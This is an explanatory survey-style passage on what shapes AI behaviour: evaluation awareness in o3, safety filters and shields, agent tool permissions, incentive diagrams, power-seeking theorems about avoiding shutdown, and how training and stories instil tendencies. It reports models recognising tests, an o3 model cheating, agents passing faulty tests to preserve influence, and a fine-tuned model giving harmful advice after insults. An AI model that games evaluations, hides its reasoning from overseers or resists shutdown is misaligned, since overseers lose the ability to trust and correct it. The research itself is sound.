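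Models can pick up this kind of reasoning without any training on safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stage of o3's training meant only to make it more capable. During that stage, the share of safety tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, but in many of the scenarios its rate of bad actions rose or stayed about as high. They note that a model can recognise a safety test and still guess wrongly what it rewards, for example by deciding that the right answer is to follow a dangerous instruction.

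Counting what models write may also miss some of their awareness. In one of the scenarios, which tempted o3 to falsify records, written reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of that training stage and the released version. Bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

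### What a clean test is worth

Much like the agent listening for the tiger, a tester has to infer something hidden from imperfect evidence, and evaluation awareness makes that evidence less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is bad. A bad model misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real, but never in one it recognises as a test. Otherwise, the model is safe everywhere. The tester runs ten tests, and the model behaves well in all of them.

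If the bad kind of model never recognises a test, it would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts, and the tester's probability that the model is bad would fall from 10% to about 0.01%. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, each run has only a 5% chance of exposing it. It would then pass all ten about 60% of the time, and the tester's probability would fall only to about 6%. Even this overstates the evidence from the tests, because the calculation treats the runs as independent. A model that recognises a particular scenario once will probably recognise it again, so repeating that scenario adds little evidence.

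Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model sometimes fails a test because it misunderstands the test's purpose, and that the same model might do better in real use. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every score is too high.

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations with a recently released model, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. These conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented scenarios do. But people may give a more capable model tasks that they never gave its predecessor, and the old conversations will not include those tasks.

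## Actions and constraints: what the system can do and influence

Changing the actions available to a system can change its behaviour even if its objective and information stay the same. Suppose somebody locks the door to the parcel robot's short corridor. The robot still minimises expected time and still assigns a 30% chance to a blockage in that corridor, but it now takes the long corridor on every trip because it has no other route.

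Adding an action can matter just as much. Suppose the 10 minutes for a blocked trip include waiting for somebody to clear the way, and that engineers now give the robot the ability to turn back. It drives for a minute before it sees the obstacle, takes a minute to return, and then spends 5 minutes in the long corridor. A blocked trip now takes 7 minutes, so the short corridor's expected time falls from 4.4 minutes to

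0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 1.4 + 2.1 = 3.5 minutes

Because the robot already preferred the short corridor, an observer would see the effect of its new ability to turn back only on blocked trips. In a building where the short corridor is blocked half the time, that ability would also change the robot's route. The short corridor would take an average of 6 minutes for a robot that has to wait and 4.5 minutes for one that can turn back, so the first robot would go the long way and the second would try the short corridor. On a day when the corridor was clear, the second robot would drive straight through, even though it would have gone the long way if it had been unable to turn back. A complete record of what a system did can therefore omit an available action that helps explain its behaviour.

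### Limits and their prices

Designers can also leave every action available and limit the results instead. Suppose the building's manager allows no more than 10% of trips to take longer than six minutes. Trips by the short corridor take longer than that 30% of the time, whether the robot waits or turns back. If the robot has to use the same route every time, this rule forces it to take the long corridor, as the locked door did.

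The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to an ordinary Markov decision process and limits the expected total of each. The best policy has the highest expected reward among those that stay within the limits. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain that this policy may have to choose some of its actions at random. For example, if the parcel robot waits at blockages and takes the short corridor on a random third of its trips, it is late on exactly 10% of all trips, and its average time falls from 5 minutes to 4.8. The robot's choices might seem capricious to the clerk, but no policy that always uses the same route achieves as low an average time within the limit.

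A common way to solve these problems is to charge the system for each unit of cost. The charge, written λ, is called a Lagrange multiplier. The robot then minimises

expected time + λ × (chance of being late − 0.1)

As with the fixed penalty for lateness, the two corridors are equally good when λ is 2. Here, however, engineers do not have to guess that figure. They raise λ while the system exceeds the limit and lower it while the system has room to spare:

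new λ = old λ + α × (chance of being late − 0.1)

The number α sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose it is 3 and λ starts at 0. The robot takes the short corridor, and λ rises by 0.6 a round until it reaches 2.4. The long corridor is now better, so the robot is never late and λ falls by 0.3 a round, to 2.1 and then 1.8. At 1.8 the short corridor is better again, and λ returns to 2.4. From then on the robot takes the short corridor in one round out of three, which is the best mixture, but it broke the limit in each of the first four rounds. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), this method is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only in the limit of infinite data.

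The final multiplier is the rate at which relaxing the limit would save time. If the manager allowed 11% of trips to be late, the robot could save 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 minutes per trip. For a robot that can turn back, the multiplier is 5, because each trip by the long corridor now adds 1.5 minutes instead of 0.6. *CLAUSE* (2025) interprets multipliers in the same way for a language agent that answers questions under limits on its steps and the tokens (short pieces of text) it processes. Each multiplier gives the accuracy that the agent would gain from one more step or token.

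Limiting the average works for lateness, but not for actions that do permanent damage. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's motors, where applying too much torque even once can ruin the hardware. A limit on torque therefore has to hold at every step.

Engineers call a constraint binding if removing it would change the best policy, and slack otherwise. A binding constraint hides what the system would otherwise do. For example, when the short corridor is locked, a robot that minimises time and one that is penalised for lateness both go the long way, although they would take different routes if the corridor were open.

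A constraint does not affect behaviour when the system would satisfy it anyway. For example, suppose two robots can turn back, but only one is required to be late on no more than 40% of trips. While blockages affect 30% of trips, both robots always try the short corridor. If blockages rise to 50%, the robot with the limit has to take the long corridor on at least a fifth of trips, while the other still always tries the short one. A tester who had watched them only at the 30% blockage rate would have had no evidence that the limit existed.

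### Filters that block unsafe actions

Some constraints are enforced by a separate component that checks each action just before the system carries it out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual parts of such a safety filter, including a monitor that measures the margin of safety and a fallback policy that supplies a safe action when the margin is too small. *ShieldNN* (2020) writes the filter as a formula:

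N(x, u) = u if u is in R(x), and N₀(x) otherwise

Here x is the state, u the action the system proposes, R(x) the set of safe actions in that state, and N₀ the fallback.

Working out which actions belong in R(x) is the difficult part, because an action that breaks no rule now can make a later failure unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a robot driving fast towards a staircase may already be too close to stop, even though it is still on the floor.

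A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how quickly a system approaches danger. Engineers choose a function b(x) that is zero or more in the safe states and negative elsewhere. In a simple version, the filter allows only actions for which

db/dt ≥ −k b(x)

Suppose b is the robot's distance from the top of the stairs in metres, k is 0.5 per second, and the robot can change speed instantly. Each second, it can then move towards the stairs at a speed of at most half its remaining distance, so the limit is 2 metres per second at 4 metres and 0.1 metres per second at 20 centimetres. If its policy always commands 1 metre per second towards the stairs, the filter does nothing until the robot is 2 metres away. It then slows the robot as the distance shrinks, so the robot never reaches the edge. A robot that needs time to brake would need a barrier function that also accounts for its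 speed.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, the guarantee holds only if the system starts in a safe state, the model of its motion is valid, and a safe command is available. On a wet floor where the brakes respond less than the model predicts, the robot could still fall. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) point out that a filter can also keep the constrained part of the state within its limits while another part grows out of control. For example, a filter that keeps a cart away from a wall might make it drop the pole it is balancing.

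Filters for systems that learn by trial and error are often called shields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to compute a shield automatically from a formal safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, but no information about the inner workings of the learning program, which may be too complicated to analyse. In most of the paper's experiments, the shield also improved learning. A review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covers the use of shields during learning and after release.

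A safety filter can make a robot look careful by overriding its policy's commands. For example, the robot may slow down near stairs when its policy would drive it over the edge. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters by the set of states in which each one stays inactive. The robot's movements show what its policy commands only in those states. To learn what the policy commands in other states, an engineer needs a log of the commands it proposed as well as those the robot executed.

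*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending filters to conversation. In its imagined example, a chatbot's reply could lead a user to put the wrong kind of bowl in a microwave, so a filter would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. This is much harder than the staircase, because nobody has an equation that predicts what a user will do after reading a reply.

### Tools and permissions

An agent that runs on a language model acts mainly by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, edit files or make payments. What it can do therefore depends on which tools its developers connect and what the surrounding software lets it do with them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues that the agent should receive a high-risk tool only when the task both requires and authorises its use. *Systems Security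 Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), however, reports that in late 2025 agents typically had access to all their tools whether or not the current task needed them.

A list of permitted tools is often too coarse a constraint on an agent. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money and takes the recipient and amount as inputs. Once the tool is on the list, the agent can pay anybody. *ToolFence* therefore has a separate language model set limits on such inputs before the agent starts work. This model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no web pages or emails, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot cause it to allow another recipient.

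*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which developers can restrict an agent. When a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, for example, developers can control whether it sees the payment tool, whether it may use the tool at this step, whom it may pay and how much. They can also control how much of the bank's response it receives and how much of its authority it may pass on to another agent. Tighter limits sometimes block legitimate actions or interrupt the user, so the paper recommends measuring these effects as well as the attacks prevented.

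In *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, a rule determines whether each call the model proposes is allowed, referred to the user, or denied. If the rule for payments is to ask the user, the software produces the question and the model only proposes to pay, but a user who sees the question each time may think the agent is considerate.

An agent's permissions limit what testers can learn about it. An agent that cannot delete files will never delete any, so the lack of deletions is no evidence of what it would do if it could. To find out, testers have to give it a deletion tool, preferably in an isolated copy of the system. The number of tools can also be a misleading measure of what an agent can do, because a single tool that runs arbitrary commands may let it delete files, send data and install programs.

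### Incentives in a causal diagram

A system's actions may affect many things in its environment, but only some of those effects help it achieve its objective. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* how to find the helpful effects with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A decision node represents the agent's choice, a utility node represents something it is optimising, and structure nodes represent everything else. An arrow from a variable to the decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

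For the parcel robot with a sensor, the diagram contains the following arrows:

blockage → sensor reading → route → travel time

blockage → travel time

The route is the decision and the travel time is the utility, which the robot wants to keep low.

There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change in the variable would change the decision. To test for one, an analyst first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that carry no information about the utility beyond what the agent's other observations provide. If a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision, a response incentive is possible. The robot's diagram has such a path from the blockage, through the sensor reading, to the route. If the robot also observed the colour of the walls, which has no connection with blockages, the analyst would delete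 the arrow from colour to the route, ruling out a response incentive on colour.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, gender has no effect on grades. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education and so their grade. The test removes the arrow from gender to the prediction, but a path remains from race through the school to the prediction. An optimal predictor could therefore respond to race without observing it. Removing the predictor's access to the school closes the path.

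An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to improve its utility. On a graph, this requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the variable, to a utility node. The parcel robot would benefit from a clear corridor, but it has no such incentive on the blockage because its choice of route cannot move a crate. Giving it an arm that could push crates aside would add an arrow from its decision to the blockage and create the incentive, without changing its objective.

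Their main example is a system that chooses a series of posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. Its information about the user comes from a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

passes the test, so the system may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for instance, that it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on.

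For example, suppose the system shows a user ten posts. The user clicks on 30% of calm posts throughout, but at first clicks on only 20% of polarising posts. After five polarising posts, the user's opinions have shifted and the click rate for polarising posts rises to 60%.

| Type of post | Clicks on the first five | Clicks on the last five | Actual total | Total predicted from original opinions |
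|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Polarising | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A system that maximises actual clicks shows the polarising posts. Everitt and colleagues' redesign instead rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. These totals, in the last column, are higher for the calm posts, so the system shows those. In the new diagram, no path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the utility, so shifting the user's opinions no longer increases the system's reward. The system still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, and therefore to show posts that the user wants.

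The redesign works only if the prediction concerns the user as they were before seeing the posts. If the model were trained on data from people who had already read a series of polarising posts, its predictions would include the effect that the designers wanted to remove. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on posts offered individually. The posts may still change opinions as a side effect, but the system no longer has an incentive to cause those changes.

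These tests identify incentives that are possible given the arrows, but do not measure them. A sensor that is right 55% of the time has the same diagram as one that is right 80% of the time, yet the parcel robot ignores the first and acts on the second. But a correct diagram with no suitable path rules the incentive out, whatever the numbers are. The definitions also concern optimal policies, so a recommender that never learned in training that polarising posts lead to higher reward later might not show such posts.

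### Why many objectives favour keeping options open

Some resources, such as money, are useful for many purposes. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

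At the end of its working life, the parcel robot can enter either a cupboard, where somebody switches it off for good, or a hall that leads to three bays. It can stay in whichever bay it chooses, and only its long-run average reward matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the cupboard and the three bays. The cupboard has the highest reward in 6 of them and a bay does in the other 18, so entering the hall is optimal in three quarters of cases.

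The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes the cupboard best, exchanging the cupboard's reward with that of any bay makes the hall the better choice. Since there are three bays, every assignment that favours the cupboard has three counterparts that favour the hall.

Turner and colleagues generalise this to cases where one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. In these cases, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the action leading to the larger set as favour the action leading to the smaller one. They prove this for every discount factor when the environment has the required symmetry and the two sets do not overlap in certain ways. They also prove a version for agents that maximise long-run average reward. This version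 applies more widely because it compares only the states or cycles in which the agent can end up.

They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across many reward functions, excluding the reward for being there now. If the rewards in the example are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the cupboard's power is 0.5 and the hall's is 0.75, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

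"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Turner and colleagues, describes a case in which Pac-Man is about to meet a ghost on its left. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score. The paper concludes that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments where the agent can't leave the shutdown state.

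The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy and can observe every state, and that the number of states is finite. Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing the agent's target can redirect its choices. A rule that always chose the cupboard, whatever the rewards, would not meet this condition.

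Developers choose the rewards for trained agents, and training favours some goals over others, so the rewards are not arbitrary. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. For example, an agent trained on a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level may have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. Training does not settle what the agent values in situations it has never met, so exchanging the values of those situations gives another goal that fits its training. If the agent could reach and keep returning to n suitable new states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when n is 9.

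Krakovna and Kramar turn this proportion into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training picks that goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. They list these as simplifications for later work to relax.

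The random choice of goal is the most doubtful of these assumptions. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would produce many more swaps that favour crime, but none of this makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) makes the related objection that designers use judgement when they choose rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this too, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that avoids the problem.

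Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the world is divided into states. If the robot's cupboard is replaced with a wing of ten connected rooms that it can never leave, where it only counts sheep, there are 13 places to end up, and the best one is in the wing for 10/13, or 77%, of the assignments. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions now favour permanent retirement. If that prediction is right, adding such a wing would be an easy remedy for the danger. If it is wrong because the robot would value all ten rooms alike, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with. A defender of the theorem could reply that the count should include only differences that matter to the agent, but identifying those requires knowing something about its goals.

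Thorstad cites the moral understanding of language models as a reason to expect better goals. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up research. Such an answer is weak evidence about how a model would act. For example, OpenAI's o3 cheated and then told METR that its cheating did not match the user's intention.

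Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking power over people, the conclusion that worries many readers of these theorems. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at others' expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the general claim and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without information about the agent's goals. For example, whether a robot gains more power from a bay with tools or a bay with a charger depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney expects the claim to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

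## Training: how past incentives leave lasting tendencies

An agent's goals and habits depend largely on how its developers trained it. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries an action, a program scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's parameters (the numbers that determine its policy) so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The parameters keep their values after training ends and the scoring stops.

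Suppose the parcel robot learns its route this way instead of calculating it. One parameter, w, sets the probability p that it takes the long corridor:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

At first w is 0, so p is 50%. The robot trains in a building where something blocks the short corridor on 60% of trips. The short corridor therefore takes 6.8 minutes on average and the long one 5, and the average of the two is 5.9. After each trip, the training procedure adds one of these amounts to w:

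After the long corridor: 0.5 × (5.9 − minutes taken) × (1 − p)

After the short corridor: −0.5 × (5.9 − minutes taken) × p

A trip that is faster than average makes the chosen corridor more likely next time, and a slower one makes it less likely. The first trip can go in three ways:

| First trip | Minutes | Change in w | New chance of taking the long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 5 | +0.225 | 56% |
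| Short corridor, blocked | 10 | +1.025 | 74% |
| Short corridor, clear | 2 | −0.975 | 27% |

The average change is +0.225. With small enough steps and enough trips, the robot will almost certainly end up taking the long corridor nearly every time. With large steps, a lucky run of clear trips could leave it using the short corridor for a very long time, because it would rarely try the other one.

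Now suppose the engineers move the trained robot to a building where the short corridor is blocked on only 30% of trips. The short corridor now averages 4.4 minutes, but the robot still takes the long one because w no longer changes. Its training in the old building explains its route, and it is now fair to say that the robot has a tendency to take long corridors.

Language models acquire tendencies in a similar way, but with billions of parameters. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, tests or other models score its responses. The resulting tendencies remain after release, when this scoring has usually stopped.

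### The behavioral selection model

Scores depend on what a system does, so training treats two systems alike if they do the same thing for different reasons. The behavioral selection model, a 2025 framework for working out the consequences, describes a system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. A cleaning robot might have one that makes it reach for litter whenever its camera detects some. A pattern's influence is how much removing it would change the probabilities of the system's actions. During training, patterns gain influence when they lead to high-scoring actions.

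Some of these patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the system predicts will bring about a particular outcome. Calling them motivations is only a way of predicting what the system does, and doesn't imply that an engineer could find them in a separate part of the machine.

The framework's main tool is a causal diagram. For a coding agent that earns reward from passing tests and from another model's rating of its work, the arrows are:

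actions → tests passed → reward → influence after release → later consequences

actions → rating → reward

To estimate how strongly training favours a motivation, one finds its target in the diagram and asks whether pursuing that target would also increase the pattern's influence after release. For example, suppose that one of ten tests is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. An agent that wants only to write correct code passes nine. Agents with any of the following motivations could pass all ten:

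| Motivation | Why the agent passes the faulty test | If developers credibly offer a high reward for a harmful act | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get reward | Passing earns reward | Takes the offer | Probably continues to do what would earn reward |
| To achieve a long-term goal | A high score preserves its influence, which it needs later | Refuses, so that developers will still release it | Seeks power that would help with the goal |
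| A mixture of narrow habits, such as making every test pass | The habit applies wherever there are tests | Depends on the habits | May behave much as it did in training |

These three agents could have identical training records. The table also shows that flawed scoring is a problem even for developers who know exactly what they want, because the motivation they intended earns a lower score than the alternatives. Developers can fix the test, or they can tell the agent during training that they want it to pass every test, so that passing the faulty one no longer means disobeying them.

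Factors other than high scores influence which motivation develops. Training can reinforce only what a system tries, and many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have scored well. Pretraining also makes some patterns more likely than others from the start. Many different long-term goals would give an agent a reason to score well, which makes the second row of the table more likely. But such an agent needs extra steps to work out why a high score serves its goal, which favours the other two rows.

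Developers also do some of the selecting when they test models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. An agent that wants only reward would accept the offer in the table and reveal its motive, while an agent with a long-term goal would refuse. Repeated testing could therefore remove the reward-seeking agents and keep those with long-term goals.

The framework has several limits. A diagram of a typical training episode predicts little if early luck in training has a large effect, as it could for the parcel robot. AI systems may also take over the design of training and shape their successors in ways that the diagram leaves out. Finally, the framework's vocabulary can describe any behaviour, since one can always say that a system was motivated to do exactly what it did. Its predictions therefore depend on assumptions about which patterns are likely to develop, and those assumptions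 are much harder to check than a score.

### What would count as a trait

A glass is fragile even while it stands unbroken on a shelf, because it would break if somebody hit it hard enough. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that claims about what AI systems can do or tend to do have the same form. They are claims about dispositions, which concern what would happen under conditions that may never arise. A capability is a disposition that varies with the difficulty of the task, and a propensity is one that varies with the incentives. Both can be written as

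P(v | c, s)

which is the probability of behaviour v in context c for a system with internal properties s. To measure a disposition, a tester keeps the system the same, varies the features of the context that might matter, and records how the probability changes.

A single average over a set of tests doesn't show how a system's choices depend on what it is told. Suppose a tester tells two parcel robots that the short corridor is blocked 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. One robot takes the long corridor whenever the rate is above 37.5%. The other picks a corridor at random every time. Each takes the long corridor on half of the trips, so both score 50% for "caution". But at a blockage rate of 90%, the first would always take the long corridor, while the second would take it only half the time.

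The tester also has to decide what counts as the system. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a glass in a protective box is still fragile, although the box and glass together may not be. Similarly, a model behind a safety filter may still tend to produce harmful outputs, even if the model and filter together do not.

A trait is a tendency that lasts across many conditions, so showing that a system has one takes evidence of consistency across situations, stability over time, and successful prediction of new cases. The robot that learned to take long corridors could provide all three. It would go the long way in other buildings and in other months, and an observer who knew this could predict its route in a building it had never entered. The original robot, which calculated its route, took the short corridor just as consistently, but it faced the same odds on every trip, so its record is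 evidence about only one situation.

For people, the situationist case goes back to Walter Mischel, who pointed out in 1968 that measures of a trait are poor predictors of what somebody does in a particular situation, with correlations that seldom exceed about 0.3. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are noisy and that averages over many acts are much more consistent. If two single acts have a correlation of 0.2, averages over two sets of 20 should have a correlation of (20 × 0.2)/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or 0.83. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that a person's behaviour varies systematically between situations, and that the pattern of variation can itself be characteristic of that person. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) recounts this proposal and reports that stable differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variation in behaviour related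 to broad personality traits. A tester can easily apply Epstein's averaging to a language model by running it thousands of times, but repeated runs of one prompt cover only one situation.

### An ideal band for each task

Tests of ability usually assume that more is better. That assumption doesn't hold for a propensity such as risk aversion, because an investor with too little can lose everything and one with too much never invests. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each test question an ideal band, the range of a propensity within which a model is likely to answer correctly.

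Their example is a system that prefers red to blue and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly, so the band is wider.

Let θ be the model's propensity, and let l and u be the lower and upper edges of the band. The probability of a correct answer is

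P = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The number a determines how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and A scales the result so that P is 1 in the middle of the band. For a band from −2 to 2 with a = 1.65, the probability of success is 100% when θ is 0, 90% when it is 1, 54% when it is 2 and 17% when it is 3. Without an upper edge, the formula becomes a standard one for ability. After a model has answered many questions, the researchers estimate its propensity as the value of θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

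A language model sets the bands in advance by applying written descriptions of each level. This avoids a circularity that Voudouris and colleagues criticise in many AI tests, where a question counts as difficult only because models get it wrong.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured twelve models on four propensities, with about 250 easy questions for each. Without any instructions about how to behave, the models differed considerably. On a scale where negative numbers mean seeking risk, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, GPT-4o −1.34 and a small DeepSeek model +1.10. System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, could shift most of these tendencies. The researchers used them to request seven levels from −3 to +3, and in most cases the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9. Extraversion was harder to shift, with a correlation of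 only 0.12 in Nvidia's Nemotron.

Propensities also helped slightly in predicting new cases. The researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly in six existing benchmarks. Adding ratings of the propensities each question called for raised the program's accuracy score by 0.019 on a benchmark it had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was a negligible 0.0015.

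In October, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed with a larger set of questions covering 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and conformity. A second language model rated the questions without seeing the intended bands. It matched both edges of the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both edges for 83.2%. The scale has only seven levels, so an error of one level is fairly large.

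### Different models on the same tasks

When a user asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, a Claude model asked which device the child had, while a GPT model gave instructions for several devices. To find out whether such differences recur, *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models the same 86 everyday tasks, three times each. A separate language model played the user, and another classified each session, without seeing which model had produced it, on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent asked questions and whether it checked its work.

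Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when a request left something out. Qwen and Google models more often filled in the gap without saying so. A user without a car might then book a hotel based on a travel plan that assumed they had one.

The researchers next built a profile of each model from a random tenth of the tasks and found its closest match among profiles built from the other tasks. This match was the same model 80% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing, and was from the same family 99% of the time. Because the two sets of tasks did not overlap, this is good evidence that models behave consistently across tasks and that their behaviour on some tasks can predict their behaviour on others. It is weaker evidence that their behaviour is stable over time or in other software, since every session used the same four tools and the same simulated user.

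Some of these habits were hard to change. Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least often on each of the 23 aspects. This raised the average frequency of those behaviours from about 3% to 22%. An instruction to use many decorative symbols worked almost every time, but telling the larger model to narrate its process raised how often it did so only from 0.6% to 2.7%.

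Further training had even less effect. The researchers trained the smaller Gemma model on sessions from Claude Opus 5, whose profile was the furthest from its own. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, its similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 afterwards, depending on the method. Because this score is an average over 23 aspects, it could hide a large change in one or two of them, but the model clearly did not adopt Opus's overall way of working.

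### Tendencies learned from stories

Training can also leave a tendency without rewarding anything. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking begins insulting the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. All the characters are human, and none of the stories is about an AI assistant.

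The researchers then tested the model as an ordinary assistant, on topics that the stories had not covered. It never gave harmful advice when users stayed polite, but it did in 16% of conversations where users insulted it partway through, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the assistant first gave safe advice, then recommended bypassing the breaker after an insult.

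Copied phrases are unlikely to explain this, because the insults and the harmful advice took a different form in each setting. A second experiment makes that explanation even less likely. The researchers trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. The model then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting somebody. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories whose characters seemed to like the work, 16% after stories whose characters seemed to dislike it, and 43% after neutral stories. Its preference between logic puzzles and comforting films or books shifted in the same direction, although neither had appeared in the stories.

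Models absorbed more from some characters than from others. In one set of stories, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training on these stories, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Swapping the animals produced the same pattern, but a system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed it. Training had left both habits in the model, and the prompt determined which one appeared more often.

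The same method showed that the assistant favoured the habits of helpers from elite universities, which would be hard to guess from talking to it. When two groups of helpers differed only in the university named on objects such as their mugs and sweatshirts, the assistant adopted the habit of the elite-university group in 49.6% of conversations and that of the other group in 21.7%.

The habit of giving harmful advice after an insult is a trait in Mischel and Shoda's sense, a stable response to a type of situation. A tester who was always polite would not see it. A tester who was sometimes rude might conclude that rudeness caused the harmful advice. That would be true but incomplete, because the same rudeness had almost no effect on the model trained on harmless stories.

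### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for tendencies in a model's internal activity. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activity when its responses express a trait and when they do not:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity while it writes should strengthen the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried this with 53 traits in two models whose weights are public, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without any intervention and the vector added no more than 10. It was "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. The remaining traits were "intractable". The natural traits were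 distributed as follows:

| Group of traits | Number tested | Natural in Qwen3-8B | Natural in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' work, such as resourceful | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Teaching young children, such as patient | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Therapy, such as empathetic | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| General style, such as sarcastic | 19 | 3 | 7 |

These defaults seem to reflect what developers train assistants to do. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 therapy traits were desirable, and included all six natural ones. The vectors most affected traits that developers usually discourage, including exaggeration, sycophancy and making things up.

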